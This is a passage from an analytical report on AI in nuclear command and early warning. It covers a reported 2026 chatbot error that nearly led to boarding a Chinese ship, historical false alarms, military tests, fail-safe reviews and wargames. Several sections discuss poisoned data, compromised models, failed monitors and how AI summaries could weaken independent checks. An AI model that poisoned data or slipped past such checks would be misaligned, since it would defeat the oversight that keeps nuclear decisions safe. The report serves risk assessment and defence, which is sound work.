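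The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report. Commanders treated it as accurate. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other, so they could not tell from its appearance that the central claim came from a chatbot.

Officials examined the report and its underlying intelligence more closely and found that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They did this only shortly before the planned operation, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Accounts of the episode do not give the time between the report's circulation and the discovery of the error, or explain what prompted the second look. The reason for the second look would be the most useful fact for exercise designers, because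 other units could copy a routine review but could not rely on one officer happening to be suspicious.

By then, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air. Officials called off the operation before anyone approached the ship, which continued its voyage.

This account comes entirely from unnamed sources. CNN cited four, but they may not all have vouched for every part. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the move towards an interception to four of them and the preparations to board to two, whereas Ynet attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to all four. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. "Almost started a war" is one source's judgement. Boarding a Chinese ship on a false charge would have caused a diplomatic crisis, but nobody can know whether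 shooting would have followed.

No official has publicly confirmed or denied the story. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not answer CNN before publication. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official later told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations and remained committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence. Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) carried the same answer, given to a Spanish news agency.

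President Donald Trump barred CNN and two other outlets from the White House on the day the story appeared, over what he called fake news. He did not say whether this story was a reason. China had not commented by then. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), a Global Times article published two days later, gave a response from Chinese analysts, not the government.

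The episode happened outside NC3 and involved no missile warning, no nuclear forces and, as far as anyone has reported, no decision by the president. But it is an example of the errors in ordinary intelligence that worry Shanahan, who wants the leaders of nuclear states to order a thorough examination of AI risks inside and outside NC3. If a missile alert had followed the boarding of the ship, officers would have judged it during a confrontation that the chatbot had helped to create.

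Other reported details suggest that the conditions behind the error were not unusual. One source told CNN that similar AI mistakes had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Officials said that offices used different tools, with no single standard for checking their output, and some intelligence officials felt pressure to produce reports faster. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for advanced AI tools for some three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels". The accounts from the source and the officials are also anonymous, and they include no counts of errors and correct reports to compare.

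### The checks and whether AI would weaken them

| Incident | Fault | Check that worked | Time until it worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NORAD, 1979 | False data from an exercise | Officers compared the screens with the satellites and radars | Under 6 minutes |
| NORAD, 1980 | Corrupted link, set off by the link's own test messages | Officers compared command posts and asked what the sensors had detected | Minutes |
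| Soviet satellite, 1983 | False data from reflected sunlight | Petrov doubted so small an attack, and radar later detected nothing | Minutes for his judgement, about a quarter of an hour for radar |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Communications loss, as a launch notice went undelivered | Radar crews followed the rocket's path | Under 10 minutes in most accounts |
| F.E. Warren, 2010 | Communications loss and loss of missile monitoring | Consoles showed the outage, and teams inspected the silos | Outage visible at once, contact restored in 45 to 60 minutes |
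| Hawaii, 2018 | False data from a drill | Staff checked with Pacific Command | About 3 minutes, then 35 more to tell the public |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | False data from a chatbot's error | Officials examined the underlying intelligence | Not reported |

The 2026 case is the hardest to match to one of the four faults. The chatbot made an ordinary error, and its answer became false data for everyone who read the report. This was not model compromise, since nobody is known to have tampered with the chatbot.

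If one AI system had prepared all the information given to the people involved in each case, the 2010 silo inspection would still have worked, because a person standing beside a missile does not need a screen to know it is there. Petrov's reasoning would probably still have worked in part. It came from his own idea of how a war would start, but it needed a plain count of missiles. A fluent summary explaining why five missiles might be the start of a larger attack could have weakened his doubts. His rule was also risky, because it would have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles.

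The checks used in 1979 and 1980 look much more fragile. In 1979, officers could compare the processed picture with reports from the sensor sites. If the AI system prepared both, this would no longer be an independent check. In 1980, the numbers changed erratically and differed between command posts, which strongly suggested an equipment fault. An AI system that wrote one consistent summary for all the command posts might discard the odd readings as noise, and officers would lose that evidence. They could still phone the radar sites, but a consistent summary would give them less reason to think of doing so.

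Hawaii's phone call would work as a check only if Pacific Command used sensors or reports that the same AI had not processed. The check on the Chinese ship depended on officials being able to read the original intelligence behind the finished report. If they had had only an AI summary of the manifest, reading it more carefully would not have helped much. Eurasia Review describes a similar danger with a hypothetical chain in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and another finds the briefing and recommends a response. The officer at the end receives three documents that agree because they all derive from the same invented strike, much as four screens agreed in 1979 because they showed the same false data.

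In 1995, an AI program that searched incoming diplomatic messages for planned launches might have matched the Norwegian notice to the radar track in seconds and given the crews the explanation they lacked. The same program could do harm if it matched a real missile to the wrong notice.

Most of these checks could therefore still work, but only if people have time to make them and can get information without relying on the AI system, such as from a separate sensor feed, a telephone call to someone with other information, or the original document. Officials checking the ship had at least enough time for aircraft to take off and a boarding team to prepare, which is more than a missile-warning crew could count on.

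### Cases nobody knows about

The seven incidents are a biased sample, because in each one people caught the error or outage and somebody later disclosed it. The public did not learn of the 1983 alarm until the 1990s. A false report that led to a wrong but unremarkable decision might never become public, particularly if nobody discovered that it was false.

The closest thing to a full count comes from Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 1980. For the 18 months to the end of June 1980, they counted 147 false indications that officers had to assess as possible attacks, about two a week, and four more serious alarms. Thousands of routine events also led to conferences. The crews were evidently well practised at dismissing false alarms, and the famous cases were a small part of their work.

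Even this count is weak evidence of how often the checks would fail in a serious case. If each of the four serious alarms had a 53% chance of getting past every check, crews would still catch all four about one time in 20, so four successes cannot rule out an intolerable failure rate. The 147 lesser alarms add little evidence, since many were probably easy to dismiss.

None of the seven cases involved a real attack, so they do not show whether the same people would have recognised one in time.

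The age of the cases also limits what they can teach. Crews in 1979 and 1980 looked at counts and symbols and did not have to assess a fluent explanation from a language model. The 2026 case involved AI, but it had no deadline of a few minutes, no trained warning crew and no nuclear forces. None of the seven cases involved a compromised model, so the public history of nuclear warning contains no example of that fault.

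## Military exercises, operational tests and official reviews

Armed forces can learn how their crews handle faults without waiting for an accident, by creating a fault on purpose and recording what happens. Nuclear commands run tests and exercises every year. The public record is fairly good on how they measure the last part of the chain, in which crews carry out an order, but has much less on the earlier part, in which people decide whether an attack is real.

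### The reliability of carrying out an order

The most detailed public evidence is SI 526-01, a STRATCOM instruction of June 2020 on how the armed services must test nuclear weapon systems. The command released it, with parts blacked out, to the Nautilus Institute under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, quotes and discusses its main passages. (Peter Hayes directs the institute. Peter Hays, who wrote *On the Precipice*, is a different author.)

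Under the instruction, each service reports the reliability of its command and control procedures. This is the probability that crews "will receive a valid Emergency Action Message", the order to use nuclear weapons, and then do everything needed to commit a weapon within the time allowed. The time is measured from when a command post transmits the message to when the weapon is released. In that period, the crew must receive the message, decode it, check that it is valid and authentic, and open any coded lock on the weapon.

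Where feasible, each flight test of a weapon begins with an exercise version of this message, so the test covers the links and the crew as well as the hardware. When a full run is impractical, the services test the sequence in phases. Twice a year the Air Force also runs simulated launches, in which missile crews turn their keys but no missile launches. Exercises called Giant Ball check the radio links between airborne launch-control crews and the missile silos. The services report twelve months of these results on a colour scale, from green at 99% connectivity to red below 96%. Because the grade comes from Giant Ball results, an outage that began and ended between exercises would not lower it.

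STRATCOM uses the crew figure to find deficiencies and trends but leaves it out of the main calculation of whether a weapon would reach its target:

probability of arrival = survival before launch × weapon reliability × penetration of defences × (1 − probability of clipping terrain)

Hayes uses illustrative numbers to show what a missile's reliability figure leaves out. If a missile works 90% of the time, but its crew has only an 85% chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it, the combined chance is 76.5%. A planner who looked only at the missile would use 90%. Hayes concludes that missile-only figures may give commanders false confidence and make a president readier to use nuclear weapons. The claim about false confidence is plausible, but he gives no example of a reliability figure influencing a leader's thinking.

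For AI-supported warning, a bigger limitation is that the figure excludes everything that happens before the order, including the satellite alert, the merging of sensor data, the conferences and the president's briefing. If a false warning led a president to order a strike and every crew carried it out on time, the procedures would score 100%. The definition also covers only valid orders, so the figure does not measure how often crews would reject a forged or corrupted one. In the terms of American doctrine, it measures positive control but not negative control. Other tests, still secret, may cover both gaps.

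The figure captures communications loss better than any other fault, because a crew that never receives the message counts as a failure. But the tests take place in peacetime. Hayes revives a 1987 argument by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, that no single number could describe a network under nuclear attack, because explosions would disturb radio signals, aircraft would move in and out of range and backup batteries would run down. General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months, but that he could not really explain why the system was so reliable. That record is impressive for such a large network, but it does not show how the network would perform in a war.

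Outsiders can't judge how strict the tests are, because the released copy omits the required number of tests and the statistical confidence levels. Each service also chooses its own method of calculating the crew figure, subject to STRATCOM's approval, so the figures for submarines and bombers may not be comparable.

Hayes recommends new measures for networks that include AI, including rates of false alarms and missed detections, performance on deceptive inputs, and the time people take to use the output. He also suggests separate reliability figures for normal operation, for a cyber intrusion that the defenders have blocked, and for a degraded network. STRATCOM may have adopted something similar since 2020. These measures would be most useful if some tests began at the sensor, with a warning that might be false, rather than at the order.

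### What Global Thunder rehearses

STRATCOM's annual exercise, Global Thunder, covers more of the chain. According to Defence24's *Global Thunder 27* (2026), it combines command-post exercises with unit operations, so staff practise planning and communication while the forces under them carry out tasks. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that General Kevin Chilton told the Senate one edition, about fifteen years ago, included more than 90 aircraft sorties, a test launch of an intercontinental missile and five days of continuous airborne command.

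Official descriptions of recent Global Thunder exercises focus mostly on readiness. U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM, 2025) opened Global Thunder 26 on 21 October 2025 and said it aimed to improve combat readiness, assure allies and demonstrate the command's capabilities. *Global Strike Airmen strengthen strategic readiness during Global Thunder 26* (Tate, 2025) reports that two bomb wings and a missile wing took part at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. Global Thunder 27 began on 22 October 2026. STRATCOM called it a "Tier 1 training event" that would challenge individuals and test the command, but did not announce a scenario.

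Global Thunder has publicly included cyberattack for years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bringing the Global Thunder* reported that one earlier edition was meant to assess the command's ability to identify and mitigate attacks, with a focus on cyber, space, missile defence and nuclear readiness. Global Thunder 17 also covered missions "from space and cyber to global strike". These descriptions could fit a test of whether crews notice false tracks on their screens, or an exercise in which crews are only handed a card reading "your network is under attack".

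Evidence about lost links is indirect. International Business Times UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s* reported that E-6B aircraft flew over the United States during the 2026 exercise. These aircraft relay orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles if the underground control centres cannot. Officials pointed to this kind of backup after the 2010 outage in Wyoming. The flights are consistent with a rehearsal of lost ground links, but according to the same article, flight-tracking data cannot show what task an aircraft had.

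No public account of Global Thunder appears to describe an AI tool, working or failing. This may only reflect secrecy, since STRATCOM has not announced even how long the 2026 exercise would last. The public record is good evidence that thousands of people practise their procedures every year under some form of cyber threat. It contains no error rates or comparison runs, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a crew would accept a false warning.

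### Cyber tests and the people who run them

Independent testers publish a little more. The Pentagon's operational testing office, led by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports to Congress each year. Its cyber assessors imitate attackers in the major military commands' exercises. In fiscal year 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio had caused critical disruptions to missions. A year earlier, it had complained that persistent shortages of money and staff limited the Pentagon's ability to test itself against teams imitating a hostile state.

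Those findings concern military networks in general. Results for nuclear systems mostly go into classified reports, even those for the new helicopter that will carry security forces around the missile fields. However, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes three small projects that are closer to NC3 and early warning.

In June 2025, testers began work with STRATCOM on the pre-planned steps that NC3 staff take as the risk to the network rises. They planned to test in fiscal year 2026 whether these steps protect the network enough at each threat level. A second project concerns how staff direct missile-warning satellites and radars worldwide to keep track of a threat as it moves between regions. The annual report gives no results for either project and does not link them to AI.

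The remaining project did involve AI. NORAD and US Northern Command wanted staff to use large language models to summarise documents. In fiscal year 2025, a test team wrote draft procedures, watched staff use them and held a field test. The team wanted to make sure that saving time this way did not reduce accuracy or introduce new risks. It expected to hand over the finished procedures by March 2026.

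Of the published official tests, this project seems to come closest to AI decision support at a nuclear warning command. It still differed considerably, because summarising documents in an office does not have to be done within minutes and the project did not cover missile alerts. The annual report gives no error rates. But the false report about the Chinese ship began with similar staff work, so the accuracy of such summaries matters even if chatbots never process radar data.

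*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, reviewed cyber tests of weapons under development, not of NC3 specifically. In one test, an intrusion alarm correctly detected the attackers, but it showed red so often that operators had stopped paying attention to it. A test that checked only whether the alarm went off would have recorded a success, even though the operators ignored it.

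DOT&E has lost capacity since then. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, and to end its contractor support. Its cyber programme continued, and DOT&E reported still working with US Cyber Command, although testers had too little data to judge whether the command's main set of tools would keep working under attack. DOT&E also called for investment in people who understand cyber operations and AI. The smaller office can still watch other people's tests, but it has fewer experts to challenge a weak test plan. A test of an AI warning system would need both nuclear and machine-learning expertise.

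### Two exercises in 1983

Even a well-run exercise may have little effect on policy. People often cite Proud Prophet, a secret American wargame of June 1983, as one that influenced it. Paul Bracken gave the best-known account in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). About 200 people took part, and the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, personally made decisions in the game. They followed actual American strategy, including limited nuclear strikes meant to persuade the Soviet side to stop. The Soviet team hit back harder, and the game ended with about half a billion dead. According to Bracken, the shock led the Reagan administration to tone down its language and drop several ideas, including limited nuclear war.

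The public record only partly supports this. The Pentagon's released report on the game is heavily redacted, which makes it hard to trace any later decision back to the game. Some of the change also began earlier. President Ronald Reagan said in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Hays recounts that two films also affected him. The television film *The Day After* left him depressed for days, and *WarGames*, about a teenager who breaks into a NORAD computer, led him to question his advisers about cyber vulnerabilities. The journalist Fred Kaplan has traced a 1984 presidential directive on computer security back to those questions, so the influence of *WarGames* on policy is arguably better documented than that of the wargame.

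Proud Prophet probably strengthened doubts that some officials already had, but the evidence does not show that it changed policy on its own. Its organisers would have had stronger evidence of its influence if they had recorded what the senior players believed about limited nuclear war before the game, immediately afterwards and a year later.

An exercise can also affect people who are not taking part. In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a command-post exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet forces responded with unusual readiness measures. In a 1990 report, made public in 2015, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. The board also criticised American intelligence agencies for dismissing the danger too confidently.

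Sceptics can point to an American intelligence estimate of May 1984, which judged that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The historian Simon Miles also used records from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), that Soviet intelligence followed the exercise closely and understood what it was. On this reading, the alerts were a precaution that later writers have exaggerated into a near-war.

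The two sides agree more about Soviet actions than about Soviet beliefs. There is good evidence that some air units raised their readiness, but it is much less certain how far up the hierarchy the fear of an attack went. According to Eurasia Review, the 1990 review included the same caveat. Even if the fear was limited to lower levels, the episode matters for anyone planning to feed false attack warnings to a crew, because the crew's response may produce radio traffic and aircraft movements that a rival can detect but cannot interpret.

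Announcing an exercise publicly is an easy precaution. On 27 October 2026, US European Command announced that Global Thunder 27 was not a response to any country or current event. The notice mattered more than usual because, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Exercice nucléaire aux États-Unis* (2026), the exercise had overlapped for two days with Steadfast Noon, NATO's 17-country nuclear exercise in Italy. But a notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the sensors, and Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995 did not reach Russian radar operators.

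### Keeping the exercise out of live systems

Exercises can mislead the side that runs them, as the 1979 false alarm showed. In October 2026, Eurasia Review published a proposal to test whether a fictional event could lose its exercise label as AI tools summarise it and pass it between staffs. NATO staff had used an AI-enabled system to write exercise material that September, and an American corps had tried AI planning tools with British and Polish partners. Neither had reported a fictional event being treated as real in operations.

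Under the proposal, exercise directors would deliberately introduce several errors:

- They would remove the exercise label from a fictional report.
- They would insert reports that contradict one another.
- They would replay an out-of-date briefing.
- They would route a simulated order towards a protected live service.

They would then record which of these the system blocked, which reached a person, and how quickly staff regained control. They would also check whether other software continued a task after the AI agent that started it had stopped. As further safeguards alongside the tests, each report would keep information about its origin through every summary and export, and training software would have limited permissions that expire.

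This test is still a proposal, and no armed force is publicly known to have run it. NATO's revised AI strategy calls for traceability and interoperable testing but does not require this test.

The proposal would cover false data and communications loss fairly well, because an unlabelled report is false data and a replayed briefing looks to the user much like a silent communications loss. It would not test a compromised model, and it would test a failed monitor only if the directors also disabled whatever normally catches missing labels. The simulated order tests permissions, so a system could pass by blocking the order and still tell a commander that a fictional missile was real.

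The test would carry some risk, because the simulated order would reach the live service if the protection failed. The first attempt should therefore use a separate copy of the network. A copy is never identical to the live system, so testers would eventually have to check the real connections, probably with orders that the receiving equipment could recognise but not carry out.

Eurasia Review addresses the objection that too many controls would make exercises slow and artificial. It proposes limiting what an exercise message can authorise outside the exercise, without making the scenario easier. This seems right for orders, but it is harder to apply to labels, because a crew that sees "exercise" on every report knows the attack is not real. The label would need to be visible to the software and the exercise staff but hidden from the players, and somebody would have to confirm that it was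 still there.

### Fail-safe reviews

While exercises test particular failures, a nuclear fail-safe review assesses whether a country's whole nuclear system is as safe as it can be from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick led the first American review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. In *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, recommends that every nuclear-armed state hold such reviews periodically. It stresses that they have a practical advantage over arms control because each state can review its own systems without negotiating with anyone.

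On 17 September 2026, Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that reviews should take AI into account because it may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that testers can adequately validate the technology. Like Shanahan, she wanted attention to extend beyond NC3 to AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. She added that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

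Williams's strongest point is about validation, since a crew might pass an exercise in March with one version of a model and face a different version in June. Hayes raises the same problem with communications, where a reliability figure from tests with old satellites may not hold for their replacements. Software usually changes much faster than satellites, so a review could specify which changes to a model require a new exercise. Williams's description of AI's role in nuclear operations as an "emerging reality" is less well supported, because her examples come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

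The main objection to fail-safe reviews is that a state reviewing itself in secret cannot prove it did so honestly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the reviews to be independent, but the reviewers would still need security clearances from the government under review, which would also decide what to publish. In June 2025, the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General completed its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which concerned the period after a nuclear attack. The evaluation is classified and no redacted version exists, so outsiders cannot tell whether the inspector general found the system sound or broken.

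Secret reviews can still be useful. A review can find a fault and get it fixed even if the public never hears about it, and a published list of weaknesses would help an attacker. The objection is much stronger when a government uses a secret review to reassure its rivals or its own citizens, because they would have to rely on its word alone. The government could partly answer this objection by publishing who carried out the review, which faults they tested, how many runs they held and how many recommendations remain open.

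Checking the results themselves would require access to records. Under STRATCOM's instruction, the services must already keep a database that explains each test failure and each excluded result in enough detail for a reader to reproduce the final figures. A congressional committee or auditors with the right clearances could use similar records to recalculate the results of an AI exercise without publishing the records.

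## Tabletop exercises and wargames with human players

Armed forces keep most results of their nuclear exercises secret, but civilian researchers can publish the results of their tabletop discussions and experimental wargames because they invent the countries, weapons and AI systems. The players usually act as a leader's advisers or cabinet, further up the chain of command than the crews who judge missile alerts.

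### Advice on an AI system under attack

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes BOUNDAR(ies), a tabletop exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran as part of a project for the US State Department. The players advised a national leader during a crisis involving four fictional countries. The project brought together AI researchers and senior people from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office. Wehsener and colleagues do not say how many players took part or how many held each view.

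The AI's role grew as the exercise went on. Players first considered adding AI to their NC3, and then faced a rival trying to match or outdo them. In the second round, the designers merged the AI's contributions into a single data stream. In the third, that stream fed a decision-support algorithm, which then came under attack. The last round added target selection to the same system. By then, one error in the original data could have affected the warning, the advice and the target list.

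Players trusted human sources more than machines and discounted the output of decision-support tools, although nobody measured the difference. Some argued that leaders have learned how much to doubt a human intelligence report but not how much to doubt an algorithm's output. Others replied that people may overrate human intelligence too. Players also worried about automation bias, which would lead people to rely too much on the tools. The two tendencies are compatible, since a person can distrust AI in general and still accept a particular summary at the end of a long shift.

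The players could discount the AI's output because the scenario identified it as AI output. The commanders in the Chinese ship case were not told that AI wrote the report, and a general distrust of AI gives little protection to someone who does not know they are reading AI output.

Some of the distrust had little to do with whether the systems worked. The AI researchers questioned whether the tools in the scenario were realistic. The policy specialists could not tell, and distrusted tools they found hard to understand. For the researchers, "explainable" referred to technical methods that show how a model reached its output, while policymakers often meant that an expert could describe the reasoning to them. In a real alert, a leader who asked why the system was reporting an attack might receive a list of influential inputs when she wanted an officer's opinion on whether to believe the report.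 Wehsener and colleagues thought that a group of decision-makers without AI researchers would probably have produced very different results.

Players often raised the fear of poisoned data, meaning data that an enemy has altered to mislead the AI. They asked how they could be sure this had not already happened, and they worried most when policymakers relied on a single system with merged data. Some proposed going back to the last dataset they trusted, but asked whether this was technically possible. It would be slow at best, because somebody would have to establish when the alteration began. Restoring the data also would not correct a model that had already learned from the altered version. During a missile warning, a crew would need a fallback prepared in advance, such as the separate sensor feeds.

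Despite these doubts, players were willing to leave the AI systems on during the crisis. Some were not comfortable relying on the systems but wanted to use the crisis to measure their accuracy. It would be hard to do one without the other, because an adviser who has just seen an AI estimate of a 90% chance of attack cannot easily ignore it when she judges the next radar report. Recording the AI's output where decision-makers cannot see it would prevent this influence. But a crisis would still be a poor test of accuracy, because it may contain only one or two serious warnings, and nobody knows at the time which are true.

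Technical participants drew a more practical distinction between an algorithm that suggests possibilities for people to check and one whose predictions are treated as already verified. They found the first easier to defend. The same software in a warning centre could be used either way. A message reading "possible launch, compare with radar" leaves the judgement to the crew, while "launch confirmed" encourages them to skip the comparison.

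Players' views also depended on a tool's purpose. They raised few objections to CasX, a program for reducing casualties, but disagreed sharply about DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation. Some thought DialY might suit a conventional battle better, or might be useful if it offered ways to reduce that risk. Others wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems, or to tell the rival that the AI was still under development.

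These are all opinions about systems the players had only heard described. No comparison group played the same crisis without the AI or without the attack on it, so BOUNDAR(ies) cannot show what difference either one made. It is more useful as a source of questions. For example, the players asked how they would know if someone had altered their data, which a test of silent faults could examine by altering the data without telling the crew.

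### Four imagined futures

The Institute for Security and Technology held another discussion exercise in Washington on 10 April 2025, with more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and members of civil society groups. Its scenario document, *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, describes four possible worlds that differ in how far states bring AI into NC3 and what international rules govern it.

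| World | AI in NC3 | International rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Stability Zone | Widespread, with people overseeing every stage | Nearly all nuclear states accept them |
| AI Arms Race | Widespread, including automatic updates to target lists | None |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Support tasks such as logistics and maintenance | Declarations and reporting, which are hard to verify |
| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious use by the United States and China, aggressive use by Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Attempts at rules fail because some states will not cooperate |

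Groups discussed what each world would mean for strategic warning, targeting and decision support. They had to name the eight to ten events that would lead to their world by 2030, look for unintended consequences and propose safeguards. They were also asked about the risks of false positives and of relying too heavily on AI-generated intelligence. Participants were instructed not to "fight the scenario".

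The scenario document records no findings from these discussions, but some of the premises its designers invented could easily be mistaken for findings. In the AI Stability Zone, states agree on rules after AI errors nearly lead to nuclear use in crises over Ukraine and Taiwan. In Asymmetric Instability, AI systems in the less cautious countries have already raised false alarms. These events are not evidence that AI causes false alarms or that near misses would lead states to cooperate.

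The premises also limited what participants could discover. The document describes the aggressive states' systems as brittle and easy to deceive, so a group working in that world could hardly conclude that they were safe. The document does include a drawback to restraint. In Human-Controlled Stability, the states that limit AI worry about falling behind rivals that do not.

That world contains the most useful idea for a later exercise. AI officially has only a minor role there, but it may have spread into intelligence filtering and cyber defence without anyone fully understanding the consequences. Shanahan has a very similar concern about AI outside NC3. Exercise staff could reproduce the problem by giving a crew an intelligence report without telling them that AI had selected its sources.

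### A crisis played by 115 teams

Experimental wargames can provide the comparison that discussions lack. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested how cyber threats to NC3 affect decisions about nuclear weapons. Teams of four to six players acted as the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State, in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour, Other State. They divided up posts such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser.

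In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a disputed region, claims the territory and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each scenario, the team chose from 16 actions and wrote a plan explaining its aims. The players then answered survey questions individually. Playing both scenarios took about three hours.

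The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four conditions. Some teams learned that they had an exploit, a cyber capability for attacking Other State's NC3. Others learned that they had a vulnerability, meaning that Other State had such a capability against them. The remaining teams had both or neither, and those with neither were the control group. Either kind of attack would have a high chance of success and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that such a powerful attack is unlikely against a network with many backups. They chose an extreme case because players who ignored it would probably ignore a weaker threat too.

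The game had 580 players in 115 teams, who played online or at sites including the Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories and venues in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. More than half of the players had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 15% described themselves as cyber experts and 16% as nuclear experts. Eighteen of the teams played only the first scenario.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, though a third put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second, 81% ordered an alert and 9% used nuclear weapons.

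| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario | Cyberattack on enemy NC3, second scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | Just over 30%, combined with the teams that had neither |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | Just over 30%, combined with the teams that had only a vulnerability |

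In the second scenario, almost 90% of the teams with an exploit ordered a nuclear alert, and the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so. Having a vulnerability also seemed to discourage cyberattacks, but only in the first, milder scenario, where 45% of the teams with only an exploit used it, about twice the rate among teams that had both.

The difference in nuclear use is unlikely to be due to chance. Nine of the 97 teams in the second scenario used nuclear weapons, and all nine were among the roughly half of teams that had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, this would happen about one time in 500. The difference in alerts is much less certain. In the first scenario, teams with an exploit ordered alerts about 11 percentage points more often, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The 21% and 11% rates of nuclear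 use each represent only a handful of teams, so they do not show that adding a vulnerability makes a team with an exploit more cautious.

Schneider and colleagues report that many teams planned delegation or automation to make up for a vulnerability, but they give no rates for either. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and intended to tell Other State about the order. Another proposed protecting its NC3 by making it autonomous.

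Their plans resemble the Soviet Perimeter system and carry similar risks. An order to retaliate for an attack on NC3 is particularly dangerous because an outage can look like an attack. If commanders had been under an order like the first team's during the 2010 outage in Wyoming, they would have had to decide whether an attack had caused it.

### Confidence and fear

Schneider and colleagues found no sign that vulnerable states were the dangerous ones. Many theorists had expected them to be, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons might use them early. No team's plan linked nuclear use to fear about its own vulnerability. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second believed it had made their team more restrained with nuclear weapons. Several explained that they doubted whether their own weapons would work.

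Having the exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote explicitly about destroying or disabling the enemy's nuclear forces, which strategists call counterforce. Twenty planned to use the cyber exploit alone, 19 to combine it with other attacks such as air strikes, and four to use other attacks without it. Many players considered the cyberattack less likely to escalate the conflict than conventional force because it was covert. Schneider and colleagues conclude that misplaced certainty about an exploit is more dangerous than uncertainty about a vulnerability.

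The claim that teams with an exploit were certain is well supported, but it is harder to show that their certainty was misplaced. The researchers had told these teams that their exploit would probably work. Nobody played Other State or worked out the results of the attacks, so the game could not prove any team's confidence wrong. The intelligence given to the two kinds of team also differed slightly. Teams with an exploit were told that it had a high chance of success, while vulnerable teams were told that, according to intelligence reports, Other State had an exploit and believed it would probably succeed. A cautious player could reasonably have trusted the first statement more.

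Two other results are better evidence of overconfidence. Nearly a third of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their second plan, and some made it central to their strategy. Many vulnerable teams planned to repair the weakness, even though they had learned that it was unclear how. A crew that suspects tampering with its AI might be just as optimistic and start using the tool again after a quick, untested repair.

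The game also supports part of Lindsay's argument about hidden damage to a rival's command system, because teams with an exploit showed the confidence he expects of an attacker. It could not test his claim about the unsuspecting victim, because vulnerable teams knew about the threat.

None of the four faults occurred in the game. No link failed, no screen displayed false data, and the players had neither an AI tool nor a monitor. The closest match is communications loss, but the vulnerable teams faced only the possibility of it. They could discuss an intelligence report at length and knew exactly what an attack would do. A crew whose link has just gone silent has minutes to act and may not know why it happened, so the teams' restraint is weak evidence that such a crew would also hold back.

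### From the game to the layout of the network

In a later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) asks how the layout of a nuclear network affects the danger from cyberattack. The article is theoretical and reports no new wargame results. It describes three routes to nuclear use. In deliberate escalation, a state chooses to use nuclear weapons as part of its strategy. Inadvertent escalation happens when a conventional attack threatens a state's nuclear forces, or appears to, and the state responds with nuclear weapons. Accidental use is a detonation or launch that the state never chose, perhaps because someone misunderstood an order.

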